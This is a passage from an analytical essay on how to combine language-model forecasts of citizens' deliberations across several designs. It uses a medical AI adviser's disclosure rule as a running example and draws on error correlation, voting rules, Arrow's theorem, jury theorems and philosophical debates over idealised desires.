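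In the Shin-Kori test, when two groups of real respondents, such as the supporters of two parties, differed by more than five points, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. This is far better than in the national surveys, perhaps because the Shin-Kori profiles included a party and the question was familiar. But a group's agents still differed from its real members by 10 to 32 points on average.

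Jang and his co-authors conclude that simulated deliberation is more promising for bringing out arguments than for forecasting, although they had no data on people's arguments to test this. An organiser could use it to check whether a booklet has left out an important point.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The Shin-Kori figures show how shared errors affect an average of several models' forecasts for one design. An ensemble instead averages forecasts for several designs, perhaps all from the same model. If that model's forecasts are biased towards letting the adviser wait, they will probably be biased that way under every design.

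Let s be the typical size of the error in one forecast (its standard deviation, in percentage points) and let r be the correlation between the errors for any two designs. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated. If r is 1, all the forecasts are wrong by the same amount. For n designs with equal weights:

variance of the error in the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

This follows from splitting each error into a part that all designs share, with variance rs², and a part specific to one design, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging leaves the first part unchanged but divides the variance of the second by n, because the separate errors tend to cancel.

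Suppose s is 10 points and r is 0.6. With eight designs, the variance is 100 × (0.6 + 0.4/8) = 65, so the typical error is its square root, 8.1 points. If the errors were independent, the typical error would be 3.5 points. Adding more designs hardly helps, since the typical error would still be 7.7 points with 1,024 of them.

Changing the weights doesn't help much either. With unequal weights, the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/n in the formula, but the shared part doesn't change.

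In the invented example, the equally weighted average is 47.5%, 2.5 points short of a majority. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a typical error of 8.1 points leaves a 38% chance that an error-free forecast would have shown a majority for letting the adviser wait. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 24%.

The correlation of 0.6 is made up. To measure the real one, someone would have to hold deliberations on the same question under several designs and compare each verdict with its forecast. Using a different model for each design may not make the errors independent, since six models from four developers all missed in the same direction on the Shin-Kori debates.

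Evidence from HABERMOLT, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, supports the same conclusion. Low and colleagues measured how similar the agents' opinions were within a discussion, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.745 for opinions that the site's own agents wrote unprompted and 0.747 for those from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase.

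When an agent first interviewed its user about the topic, the score fell to 0.649. This result comes from only 33 opinions, but it suggests that interviewing users may separate the agents more than switching models does.

### Real differences between designs and false ones

The forecasts in an ensemble can differ because the designs really would lead the public to different conclusions, or because the forecasts are wrong by different amounts. The company needs to know which, because better models or more testing can reduce only the forecasting errors. If the designs really do lead to different verdicts, even a perfect forecaster would predict that disagreement, and the company would still have to decide how much weight to give each design.

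The eight forecasts in the example have a standard deviation of 10.2 points. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points would produce about that much spread even if every design led to the same verdict. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would produce a spread of only 6.3 points, because the shared part moves all eight forecasts together. Subtracting the error variance from the observed variance then leaves about 8 points of real difference between designs, compared with about 2 points if the errors are independent. Shared errors therefore distort the average but not the comparisons between designs, which are affected only by the separate errors.

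The monologue results suggest that simulations may miss real effects of grouping. Simulations can also produce false differences, as when GPT-6-sol gave a different answer 16% of the time after the team merely repeated the survey question. A company that reworded its prompts slightly for each design could mistake effects of the wording for effects of the design.

The results of real deliberations also vary by chance. In the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Hewitt and his co-authors say their benchmark has to assume that another random sample of the public would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way. A forecast that misses the result of one event may therefore be better than it looks, and one that matches it may have been lucky.

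Holding a few real deliberations would probably improve the ensemble's accuracy more than running thousands of extra simulations. Suppose the company holds deliberations under two of its eight designs, averages the two forecasts' errors, and corrects all eight forecasts by that amount. Under the assumptions above, and ignoring chance variation in the deliberations themselves, the typical error in the combined figure falls from 8.1 points to 3.9, or to 5.9 with only one deliberation.

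The correction assumes that forecasts for the untested designs are wrong in much the same way as those for the tested ones, so the company should test two designs that differ as much as possible. It could hold one event with a booklet, mixed groups and a secret ballot, and another with hearings, like-minded groups and a joint statement. The forecasts are 54% and 35%. If the real results were only three points apart, the company would have good reason to think that much of the variation in its table came from the simulation.

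## Averaging, voting and ranking across designs

Even if the company trusted its eight forecasts completely, it would still have to choose a rule for combining them. Different rules give different results from the same forecasts, even when every design has equal weight.

| Rule | Result | May the adviser wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean support | 47.5% | No |
| Median support | 51.5% | Yes |
| Majority vote among the designs | 5 to 3 in favour | Yes |
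| One design drawn at random | Yes with probability 5/8 | Depends on the draw |

### Margins and sides

The mean depends on how far each design's forecast is from 50%. Five designs forecast a yes majority, exceeding 50% by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, or 21 points in all. The other three fall short by 6, 15 and 20 points, or 41 in all. The net shortfall of 20 points, divided among eight designs, puts the mean 2.5 points below 50%. A vote among the designs ignores the size of these margins, so a forecast of 51% cancels out a forecast of 30%.

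If each design were a real event with 500 participants, 1,900 of the 4,000 people would say yes, so the mean is 47.5%. Voting across designs works like an election with constituencies, where a party can win most of the seats with a minority of the votes if it wins seats narrowly and loses the others heavily.

The median is the middle forecast or, with an even number of designs, the midpoint of the two middle ones, here 51% and 52%. It falls on the same side as the vote unless the designs split evenly. Extreme forecasts barely affect it. If the forecast of 30% were 10% instead, the mean would drop to 45%, but the median would stay at 51.5%.

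Whether that is an advantage depends on why the extreme forecasts are extreme. The two lowest figures, 30% and 35%, come from like-minded groups that attended hearings. If people in those groups mostly pushed each other toward stronger views, their margins are exaggerated, and the median or the vote limits the distortion. If they worked out an argument that the mixed groups missed, the large margins are evidence of how persuasive it is, and a vote discards that evidence.

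Voting has some formal support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to changes in the votes (extra votes never hurt an option, and they break a tie in its favour). If the designs are the voters, treating all voters alike means giving the designs equal weights, which is in dispute. Treating both options alike may also be wrong. A hospital might hold that an adviser should keep quiet only if a clear majority of the designs, say two thirds, favour silence, and five out of eight falls short. May's theorem also covers only rules whose inputs are votes for one side or the other, so it gives no reason to turn percentages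 into votes.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) supports voting with a different argument. If nobody knows how voters' preferences are distributed, a bad rule might agree with each voter at most half the time, so doing the opposite of what it recommends would serve everyone at least as well. Only weighted majority rules without ties avoid this under every possible distribution. Many weightings meet this condition, so the argument doesn't determine how much weight the company should give each design.

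The median is one of the quantile rules, which pick the value at a fixed position in the ordered list. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) derives these rules from robustness requirements, without assuming anything about how errors arise. This supports using the median, but it also supports other quantiles. A cautious company could use the third-lowest of the eight forecasts, which is 44%, and so require six of the eight forecasts to show a yes majority before it lets the adviser wait.

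Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing such a procedure is a moral decision, not just a technical one. They are writing about AI systems that follow people's collective preferences, but the table above illustrates their point. A company that had seen the eight forecasts could get the answer it wanted by choosing between two defensible rules, without changing the weights. It should therefore commit to a rule before it sees any forecasts.

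### Close votes and uncertain forecasts

In this example, errors in the forecasts matter more than the choice between mean, median and vote. Correcting all eight forecasts would produce a yes under all three rules if they were three points too low, and a no if they were three points too high. In the Shin-Kori test, the average of six models was about 18 points off.

A vote among forecasts also hides how uncertain each one is, since it counts a forecast of 51% as a full yes. Suppose again that a forecast's typical error is 10 points and that errors follow a bell curve. The design forecast at 51% then has only a 54% chance of producing a yes majority, while the design forecast at 30% has a 98% chance of producing a no. Adding up the chances of a yes for all eight designs gives 3.65, so if the company held all eight events, it should expect fewer than half to favour waiting, even though five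 of the eight forecasts do. This expected number is the same whether or not the errors are correlated.

A company that wants to use voting should therefore add up these chances instead of counting each forecast as a yes or a no. The sum partly reflects the margins, because a forecast far from 50% is less likely to be on the wrong side.

### Drawing a design by lot

The company could also draw one design at random, with equal chances, and adopt its verdict, which would be one that some fair deliberation is predicted to reach. Because the company would need only one verdict, it could skip the forecasts and spend the money on a real event. On the assumptions above, that event would have about a 46% chance of ending in a yes, compared with 62.5% if the company used the forecast for the drawn design.

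The drawback of a lottery is that two companies with the same ensemble could end up with opposite rules for patients with the same illness, and neither could give a reason other than the draw. Writing about personal choices in *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) says that flipping a coin seems sensible for choosing a box of cereal but too casual for choosing a whole life. A lottery is much better suited to the millions of small questions that Leike had in mind, where each design would get its share of the decisions over time, than to a rule about telling patients that they may be dying. The company would also have to draw in public, and only once, or it could keep drawing until it liked the result.

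### Three or more options

The question has had two answers so far, but the company could add a third. The adviser could wait until the patient asks, offer to discuss the prognosis, or tell the patient unprompted. Suppose each design now produces a ranking of these options.

Plurality rule picks the option that more designs rank first than any other. The Borda count, which the French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda defended in the eighteenth century, gives each option points for its place in each design's ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none, and the option with the highest total wins. Borda's contemporary Nicolas de Condorcet preferred to compare the options two at a time. An option that beats or ties with every other option in these pairwise votes is a Condorcet winner.

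The table shows three invented sets of rankings. In each set, waiting ranks above telling under five of the eight designs, as in the original forecasts.

| Rankings (number of designs) | Plurality | Borda points | Pairwise votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compromise:** wait, offer, tell (3); offer, wait, tell (2); tell, offer, wait (3) | Wait and tell tie with 3 each | Offer 10, wait 8, tell 6 | Offer beats both others 5 to 3 |
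| **Majority favourite:** wait, offer, tell (5); offer, tell, wait (3) | Wait wins with 5 | Offer 11, wait 10, tell 3 | Wait beats both others 5 to 3 |
| **Cycle:** wait, tell, offer (3); tell, offer, wait (3); offer, wait, tell (2) | Wait and tell tie with 3 each | Tell 9, wait 8, offer 7 | Wait beats tell 5 to 3, tell beats offer 6 to 2, offer beats wait 5 to 3 |

In the compromise case, offering comes last under plurality, although it would beat either rival head-to-head. Plurality counts only first choices, so the six designs that rank offering second add nothing to its total.

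In the majority-favourite case, five designs rank waiting first, but the Borda count picks offering because the other three designs rank waiting last and no design ranks offering below second. *Robustness of voting mechanisms to external information in expectation* (2024) explains that Borda gives options credit for being ranked highly even when they are not ranked first, so polarising options lose more easily than under plurality. Borda and Condorcet disagree here for much the same reason as the mean and the vote do. The Borda count partly reflects how far apart a design places two options, while a pairwise vote counts only which one is ahead.

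The cycle has no Condorcet winner because a majority of designs would rank another option above whichever one the company chose. The rankings behind the cycle are plausible. For example, some publics may rank offering last because asking patients whether they want to hear their prognosis already tells them it is bad.

The cycle also shows a weakness of the Borda count. Telling wins with nine points and offering comes last with seven. If the company removed offering from the menu, waiting would beat telling by 5 to 3. Whoever writes the list of options could therefore change the winner by adding an option that has no chance of winning.

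### Arrow's theorem

No method based on rankings avoids all such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in the middle of the twentieth century. The Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Social Choice Theory* names the four conditions, which for an ensemble would be:

- Universal domain: the method works for any rankings the designs produce.
- Pareto: if every design ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
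- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined order of two options depends only on how the designs order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single design always determines the combined ranking.

With three or more options, no method can meet all four conditions and always produce a ranking free of cycles. Pairwise voting fails because it can produce cycles, and the Borda count violates independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some people agree with the political scientist William Riker that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion, while others reject some of the conditions as unreasonable.

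The theorem matters less for an ensemble than for an election. It rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but the company only needs one that works for the rankings it has, and it may be able to predict that these won't produce a cycle. Pairwise votes don't produce a cycle if the options lie on a line, from saying least to saying most, and no design ranks the middle one last. In the table, the cycle is the only case where any design ranks offering, the middle option, last.

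The company also has more information than rankings. Arrow's theorem covers methods that use only the order of the options, and the economist Amartya Sen took it to show that good social choices need more information than that. Sen wanted to add comparable measures of people's welfare, which are hard to get. Support shares are much easier to compare across designs, since 60% of participants means the same thing after a booklet as after a hearing. If the company forecasts the share of participants who would accept each option and averages those shares across designs, it always gets a ranking without cycles. Removing one option also leaves the order of the others unchanged, provided that participants judge each option separately. However, averaging again lets a few designs with large margins outweigh the rest.

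### Voting with predicted votes

Another way to choose a rule is to ask which one copes best with forecast errors. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied this for a system that predicts people's votes instead of collecting them each time. They built it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which organisation receives each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 choices between two possible recipients. The researchers used these choices to train a model of each person's preferences, and the models predicted such choices correctly about 90% of the time. When a donation arrives, the models rank hundreds of possible recipients and a voting rule combines the rankings.

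The researchers wanted a rule that would probably give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They assumed that each person has a true ranking and that the model's prediction scatters around it. The probability of a prediction is multiplied by a constant, φ, for every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. Predictions are nearly perfect when φ is close to 0 and random when it is 1. When φ is 0.5, two neighbouring options in the true ranking are predicted in the wrong order one time in three.

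Under these assumptions the Borda count is robust. For any ε above zero, if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, they stay in the right order with probability at least 1 − ε^n, where n is the number of voters. Kahng and his co-authors also simulated 100 voters with 40 options. When the true rankings clustered around a single order and φ was 0.3 or less, no two options swapped places. With noisier predictions, swaps occurred mainly between options with close scores.

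The researchers proved that a large family of rival rules is not robust in this way. These rules rank options by pairwise majorities whenever the majorities contain no cycle. In an electorate much like the one in the proof, 55% of voters rank option X first and Y second, while 45% rank Y first and X at the bottom of a long list, so a majority prefers X to Y. If φ is 0.5, the predictions reverse X and Y for a third of the first group but almost never for the second, where the two options are far apart. Only about 37% of the predicted rankings then put X above Y, so the predicted majority prefers Y. Adding voters makes this wrong majority nearly certain.

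The Borda count would put Y well ahead of X with or without the errors. Its result is stable here partly because it already differed from the majority's choice. A company that thinks the majority's favourite should win gains little from a rule that reliably picks something else. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two theorems are not directly comparable, since each uses a different measure of the gap between options.

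*Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017) finds a similar pattern among rules that choose several winners, which a company might use to draw up a shortlist. A version of Borda was the most robust of the rules it examined, and rules that aim at proportional representation were among the least robust. A company that wants its shortlist to reflect minority verdicts might have to accept a less stable list.

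The case for Borda is much weaker when the voters are eight designs. The theorem's guarantee gets stronger with more voters, and its proof assumes that their errors are independent. Forecasts from one language model probably share much of their error, and no voting rule can correct an error that all the votes share. Suppose the model ranked telling one place too low under every design that doesn't already put it last. In the cycle, telling would then lose six Borda points and drop from first to last.

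Kahng and colleagues contrast their system with an earlier one for self-driving cars, which drew on 1.3 million voters. Its designers merged the individual models into a single model of society's preferences so that almost all reasonable voting rules would give the same result, but this may have made the system considerably less accurate. An ensemble could likewise average its simulated publics into one before producing a verdict, but the company then could not see how much the designs disagree.

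### Linked questions

Suppose the company also wants to know why the publics reach their verdicts, so that the adviser can apply the same reasons to cases nobody has discussed. It asks about two premises: that patients who don't ask usually don't want to know yet, and that waiting rarely harms them. Participants agree that the adviser may wait if and only if both premises are true. The table takes three of the eight designs, all with a secret ballot, and adds invented forecasts for the premises.

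| Design | Don't want to know yet | Waiting rarely harms | May wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet, mixed groups | 70% (yes) | 65% (yes) | 54% (yes) |
| Hearings, mixed groups | 60% (yes) | 46% (no) | 44% (no) |
| Hearings, like-minded groups | 35% (no) | 60% (yes) | 30% (no) |
| Vote among the designs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean support | 55% | 57% | 42.7% |

Each design's verdicts are consistent, but most designs accept each premise and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two. This is the discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces its modern study to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who described a court of three judges. The defendant is liable if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. A majority of the judges accepts each point, but only one judge accepts both, so a majority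 also finds the defendant not liable.

Averaging leads to the same difficulty. The three means are consistent as descriptions of people, since 55% can accept one premise and 57% the other while only 42.7% accept both. They contradict each other once the company turns them into a yes or a no for each question.

The premise-based procedure combines the verdicts on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, which here is that the adviser may wait. This gives the company a consistent set of reasons, but it overrules two of the three designs on the question that matters most to patients. Whoever drafts the questionnaire also gains influence over the result, because it depends on how they divide the question into premises.

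The conclusion-based procedure combines only the verdicts on the conclusion, and it requires the adviser to speak up. This follows what most designs would decide about the action but leaves the company without reasons to give. If a patient's family asked why the adviser raised the prognosis, the company couldn't say that the publics thought patients wanted to know or that waiting was harmful, because the combined verdict on each premise is negative.

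The company could also settle the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers limit later ones. If it first answered no to the conclusion and then accepted that patients don't want to know yet, it would have to conclude that waiting is harmful. If it instead accepted second that waiting isn't harmful, it would have to conclude that patients do want to know. Another method is to choose the consistent set of answers that differs from the designs' answers in the fewest places. Here the three designs' own sets tie, with four differences each, so this method doesn't decide between them.

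An impossibility theorem applies here, as it does to rankings. When questions are connected enough, as these are, only a dictatorship, in which one design's answers always prevail, can accept any consistent input, always return complete and consistent answers, respect unanimous answers and settle each question solely by the verdicts on that question. Drawing a design by lot makes one design the dictator but gives each the same chance. The company would get a consistent set of reasons and verdict, but both would depend on chance.

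### Giving each ideal self a vote

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what is good for one person. According to idealising subjectivism, this depends on what the person would want if they were fully informed and reasoned well. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink a glass of petrol that they think is gin. Their wish gives them no reason to drink it, because they would lose the wish if they knew it was petrol.

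Horne argues that there are many equally good ways to idealise a person, and that they lead to different ideal selves. His example is Greenie, who cares strongly about the environment and also wants health, friendship and interesting work. Her ideal selves include a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist and a green-tech investment banker, but also an eco-terrorist and the leader of a death cult. Each has full information and reasons without error, yet they disagree about what she should do. The "democratic solution" gives each ideal self one vote.

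Horne expects the vote to drift towards the middle because the radical selves would tend to cancel each other out. If the careers lay on a single line and the voting rule always chose a Condorcet winner where there was one, the winner would be the option closest to the median voter. He doubts that these conditions hold, since it is unclear why careers should be ordered by how extreme they are. Plurality voting may also produce deadlock when there are many selves and options, and it ignores everything ranked below first place. The Borda count uses more information, and ideal selves could fill in long ballots instantly, but Arrow's theorem and options that can't be compared may still prevent a clear result. A pessimist would say that the procedure can settle what to have for breakfast but not choices such as a career. Horne is fairly confident that some voting rule could overcome these problems.

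Horne's main objection is that the result is too loosely connected to what motivates the person it is meant to guide. Hardly anyone could work out how their ideal selves would vote. If Greenie did learn the result, she could remain unmoved without being irrational, partly because the selves who voted for it may have had conflicting reasons. This matters to subjectivists, who want a person's reasons to stay close to what can motivate them. Horne does not consider the objection decisive, but he prefers a solution in which the actual person chooses which ideal self to trust.

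The part about access is weaker when applied to a public. Citizens can't simulate a deliberation in their heads, but the company can publish the eight forecasts and their average, which anyone can check with a calculator. Readers would still have to trust the model behind the forecasts, unless the company tested some of them against real events.

The part about motivation changes more. Nobody expects a collective decision to motivate every citizen, and people routinely obey laws they voted against. But those people had a vote and could argue their case before losing, whereas no actual citizen has taken part in an ensemble of forecasts. Someone who dislikes the result can reasonably ask why a simulated majority should count against them, and improving the voting rule would not address that objection.

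The worry about conflicting reasons partly applies here. Parties in a coalition often support the same bill for different reasons, and the bill is still binding. But considered judgment was attractive partly because people change their minds for reasons they endorse. If the publics that read the booklet accept waiting because patients should control what they hear, and a public that attended hearings accepts it because doctors break bad news better than software, no shared reason supports the combined yes. The company could publish the main arguments from each design next to the combined figure, so that citizens could at least see which of them they accept.

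### Verdicts that no design would produce

A combined verdict can also differ from every verdict that went into it. This is usually harmless for a single percentage, such as the 47.5% support in the example, which no design produces. It becomes a problem when the company has to act on the combined verdict and no public would want that action.

Suppose the publics also decide when the adviser should raise the prognosis with a patient who hasn't asked. The publics in the four booklet designs choose day 14, to give the patient time to ask, while those in the four hearings designs choose day zero, because some treatments must start within a week. The mean and median are both day seven, which is too late for those treatments and gives the patient only half the time the booklet publics thought necessary. With an odd number of designs, the median would at least be a date that some public had chosen.

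Other combined verdicts are good compromises. Suppose participants can approve as many options as they like. Under the four booklet designs, 70% approve of waiting, 60% of offering and 20% of telling. Under the four hearings designs, the figures for waiting and telling swap. Offering has the highest average, at 60% against 45% for each of the others, although it doesn't come first under any design. In this case, averaging selects an option that a majority approves of under every design.

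The company can tell the two cases apart by adding the seven-day average to the options and forecasting its support under each design. If most participants would accept seven days as a compromise, the company can adopt it. If they would reject it under all eight designs, the company should choose between zero and 14 days, even if it has to draw lots to break a tie.

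## What the combined verdict could stand for

Suppose the company chooses the equally weighted mean and announces that considered public support for letting the adviser wait is 47.5%. Nobody has deliberated, so this number isn't a count of votes.

The company could interpret the combined verdict of 47.5% in three ways. On the measurement reading, the public has one considered judgment, each design measures it imperfectly, and 47.5% is an estimate of it. On the forecast reading, 47.5% is a prediction of what people would conclude if they actually deliberated. On the definition reading, considered judgment is whatever the procedure produces, so there is no separate fact for the number to match. The company needs to know which reading it is using, because each has a different test for whether the weights are correct.

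### Measuring one judgment

A nurse can average the results from three imprecise thermometers because the patient has one temperature and the errors partly cancel. On the measurement reading, the eight designs are like those thermometers, each giving an imperfect estimate of the same public verdict.

The best-known mathematical support for this idea is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that judges are competent, meaning that each picks the correct option with the same probability, which is above one half. It also assumes that they are independent, meaning that whether one judge is right makes no difference to the chance that another is. If both assumptions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of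 judges (as long as the number is odd) and approaches certainty.

If three judges each have a probability p of 0.6 of being right, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, raising that figure above 80% takes 17 judges when p is 0.6, 71 when p is 0.55, and 1,771 when p is 0.51. Each judge is like a toss of a coin slightly biased towards the truth, so a majority of many judges is more likely to be right than a majority of a few.

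The verdicts from different designs are almost certainly not independent. Groups in different designs never meet, so they can't influence each other, but the same things can influence all of them. Every panel consists of people willing to give up a weekend, so if people who stay at home trust AI less, all eight designs underrepresent that distrust. Using a single language model for all eight forecasts adds another shared error. Participants also share a culture, perhaps one in which families shield the sick from bad news. That culture could be a source of error if the target is what is best for patients, but not if the target is what this particular public thinks, because the culture is part of that public's thinking.

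Shared influences limit how accurate the majority verdict can become as designs are added. Suppose the circumstances that all designs share are favourable 75% of the time and misleading the other 25%. Each design is right 70% of the time in favourable circumstances and 30% of the time in misleading ones, which makes it right 60% of the time overall, as before. But a majority of 17 designs is now right 73% of the time instead of 80%, and adding more designs cannot raise that figure above 75%.

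The encyclopedia entry traces this to a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, that judges are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Judges become independent once all their shared influences are held fixed, but some of those influences are misleading, and under them each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. Eight designs can't compensate for an argument that nobody in the country has thought of. Averages of percentages have a similar limit, since they approach the truth only if the estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors cancel in the long run.

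If one considered judgment exists, the weights should follow reliability. For independent judges choosing between two options that start out equally likely to be correct, the best rule is a weighted majority vote in which each judge's weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's probability of being right. A design that is right 80% of the time gets about 3.4 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time, enough to outvote three of them. A design that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because a yes from it is evidence for no. Weights in an ensemble can't be negative, so the company would drop that design.

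On the measurement reading, these weights are correct or incorrect as a matter of fact, which is its main appeal. But they are very hard to find. A nurse can check a thermometer in melting ice because the ice's temperature is known, but the company has no known considered judgment to check a design against. If it holds a real event with a booklet, mixed groups and a secret ballot, it learns how good its forecast for that design was, but not how close the design comes to the public's considered judgment.

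### Whether there is anything to measure

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, say the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists. The encyclopedia entry points out that the correct answer can be a fact that a society has constructed rather than a moral truth independent of what people think, as long as that fact exists before the decision and doesn't depend on who decides or how.

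Considered public judgment may not meet that last condition, because different fair deliberations may reach different verdicts. The measurement reading requires something that stays the same across designs, such as a settled disposition to reach one answer, which each design disturbs slightly.

A defender could look for that fact in individuals. In some jury theorems, each voter tries to identify what is best for themselves, and an option is collectively correct if it is correct for most people. Perhaps there is a fact about whether each citizen would be better off with an adviser that waits, and the target is the share who would be. But what that share is is a different question from which rule is best for patients in general, or which rule a public should impose on patients who disagree. If booklets lead participants to think about themselves and hearings lead them to think about other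 patients, participants in the two designs are answering different questions, and an average of their verdicts would not measure the answer to either.

### Forecasting a real event

A company that expects a regulator to convene a citizens' panel next year has a practical reason to predict the panel's verdict. It doesn't know which design the regulator will use, so it should weight each design by the probability that the regulator will use it. The formula for combined support then gives the expected result.

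Suppose the company puts a 45% chance on a design with a booklet, mixed groups and a secret ballot, and a 25% chance on the same design with hearings instead of a booklet. It gives 10% to each of the two designs with mixed groups and a joint statement, and 2.5% to each of the four with like-minded groups. Expected support is 50.5%. If the forecasts for the individual designs are exact, the chance of a yes majority is 70%, the total weight of the designs that produce one. On the forecast reading, therefore, the mean predicts the share of yes answers, and the weighted vote gives the probability that yes wins.

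This reading comes closest to solving the measure problem because its weights are ordinary probabilities. The company can estimate them from what organisers have done before and revise them when the regulator publishes its plans. Leike adopted a similar reading when he proposed judging simulated panels by how often they reach the same decisions as real ones.

Weighting formats by how often organisers use them makes considered judgment depend on institutional habit. Like-minded groups get a combined weight of only 10% here because organisers rarely use them, although by assumption they are just as fair as mixed ones. Suppose expert hearings become cheaper, so that the 45% and 25% weights are swapped. Expected support falls from 50.5% to 48.5%, and the majority for waiting disappears, although no citizen has changed their mind or heard a new argument. The new figure is right as a prediction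 about next year's panel, but it would be strange to tell patients that the public's considered view of their care had changed because hearings had become cheaper.

The forecast reading also works badly if the company would run the event itself. The company could change the correct weights by changing its plans, and if it firmly committed to one design, that design would have a weight of one.

### Letting the procedure define the answer

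On the definition reading, deliberation makes its verdict correct, just as the draw in a fair raffle makes someone the winner. This reading doesn't require a hidden judgment for the designs to detect, but it makes it harder to explain why the public has to deliberate at all, when a quick opinion poll would also produce a result.

The same difficulty arises for idealising subjectivism, the view behind Horne's ideal selves. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel replies to a challenge from David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005). Enoch asks why subjectivists, who think things are good for a person because the person wants them, count only informed wants. People replace a weak watch battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch determined the time, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading," and nobody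 would have that reason to replace the battery. Likewise, improving people's desires makes sense if the improved desires better track an independent fact about what is good for them, but subjectivists deny that there is such a fact.

Enoch rejects several other explanations. Subjectivists could reply that informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones, but he thinks a theory needs some rationale beyond giving the right results. They could also point out that people ordinarily trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing, but Enoch thinks the best explanation for this is that people believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent facts about value. He concedes that his argument leaves room for subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many prominent subjectivists do this.

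Sobel replies that information shows people what they are choosing. A careful taster who wants to find out which ice cream they like best cleans their palate between flavours and varies the order. These steps give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and they make sense even if nothing but the taster's liking makes a flavour the favourite. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real option. Sobel also denies that subjectivists must start from actual desires. A traveller who asks locals where to eat doesn't find their advice alien just because it might create a new desire. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

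If Sobel is right, a defender of the definition reading can say that deliberation is better than a quick poll because participants who have met doctors and bereaved families know better what they are voting for. The defender can also rank some designs on the same grounds. For example, the company would have a reason to prefer hearings to booklets if hearings gave a much more accurate picture of life with each kind of adviser.

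But an ensemble contains the designs that remain after all such reasons have been applied. Sobel mentions Arthur Ripstein's objection that nobody can choose among the many possible idealisations without judging their results by an independent standard. Sobel answers that accuracy can guide the choice. But it can't when two designs are equally accurate and produce different verdicts, so Ripstein's objection still applies in those cases.

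Accuracy may not be the purpose of every feature of a deliberation. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. Deliberation may also have very different roles. A booklet informs people, a secret ballot protects them from pressure, and the way people are grouped affects which arguments they hear. A design could do better on one of these and worse on another, with no common scale for comparing them.

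On the definition reading, an average doesn't approximate anything until someone sets the weights. Considered support is 47.5% under equal weights and would be 50.5% under the regulator's probabilities, and neither figure is closer to the truth. Similarly, the decathlon's scoring table determines how much a good javelin throw counts against a slow 1,500 metres, and the winner is whoever gets the most points under that table. People can criticise the table as unfair or badly designed, but they can't call it an inaccurate measurement of who won.

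The company can likewise defend its weights as fair, simple or acceptable to the public. It can't argue that errors in the designs cancel out, because without a target only the forecasts can be wrong. It should also fix the weights, like the combination rule, before it sees any forecasts. Sobel doubts that subjectivists chose full information to rig their results, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. A company that already has eight forecasts can't use that defence, because it can calculate which weights would give the verdict it prefers.

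### Facts and values

Most public questions involve both facts and values. A defender might therefore use the measurement reading for the largely factual parts, such as whether a delay harms patients, and the definition reading for the values, such as how much a patient's peace of mind should count against time to say goodbye.

The mixture is coherent if the company can separate its two parts. With mixed groups and a secret ballot, forecast support is 54% with booklets and 44% with hearings. The company may suspect that the gap arises because experts at the hearings mention treatments that must start within a week and the booklet doesn't. It can test this by adding the treatments to the booklet and forecasting again. If support falls to 46%, the missing information accounted for eight of the ten points, and the company should use the corrected booklet rather than give the old one less weight.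 If support stays at 54%, the gap has another source, which may be another missing fact or a real conflict of values.

People disagree about where to draw the line between facts and values. Two people can agree on every symptom of a patient who lies awake dreading a conversation and still disagree about whether the adviser has harmed that patient. How the company classifies the question can change the result, because it gives more weight to the more reliable designs if it calls the question factual but has to stipulate the weights if it calls the question one of values.

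The mixture also helps less than it appears to. A clinical trial is a far better way than a citizens' panel to find out whether delay harms patients, so the company should settle such facts first and give the results to every panel. That leaves the ensemble mostly with conflicts of value, and the defender has already conceded that the weights for those must be stipulated.

A defender can't use both readings for the same part of a question. They can't claim that averaging cancels the designs' errors and then, when asked for evidence of a true answer, reply that the procedure defines it.

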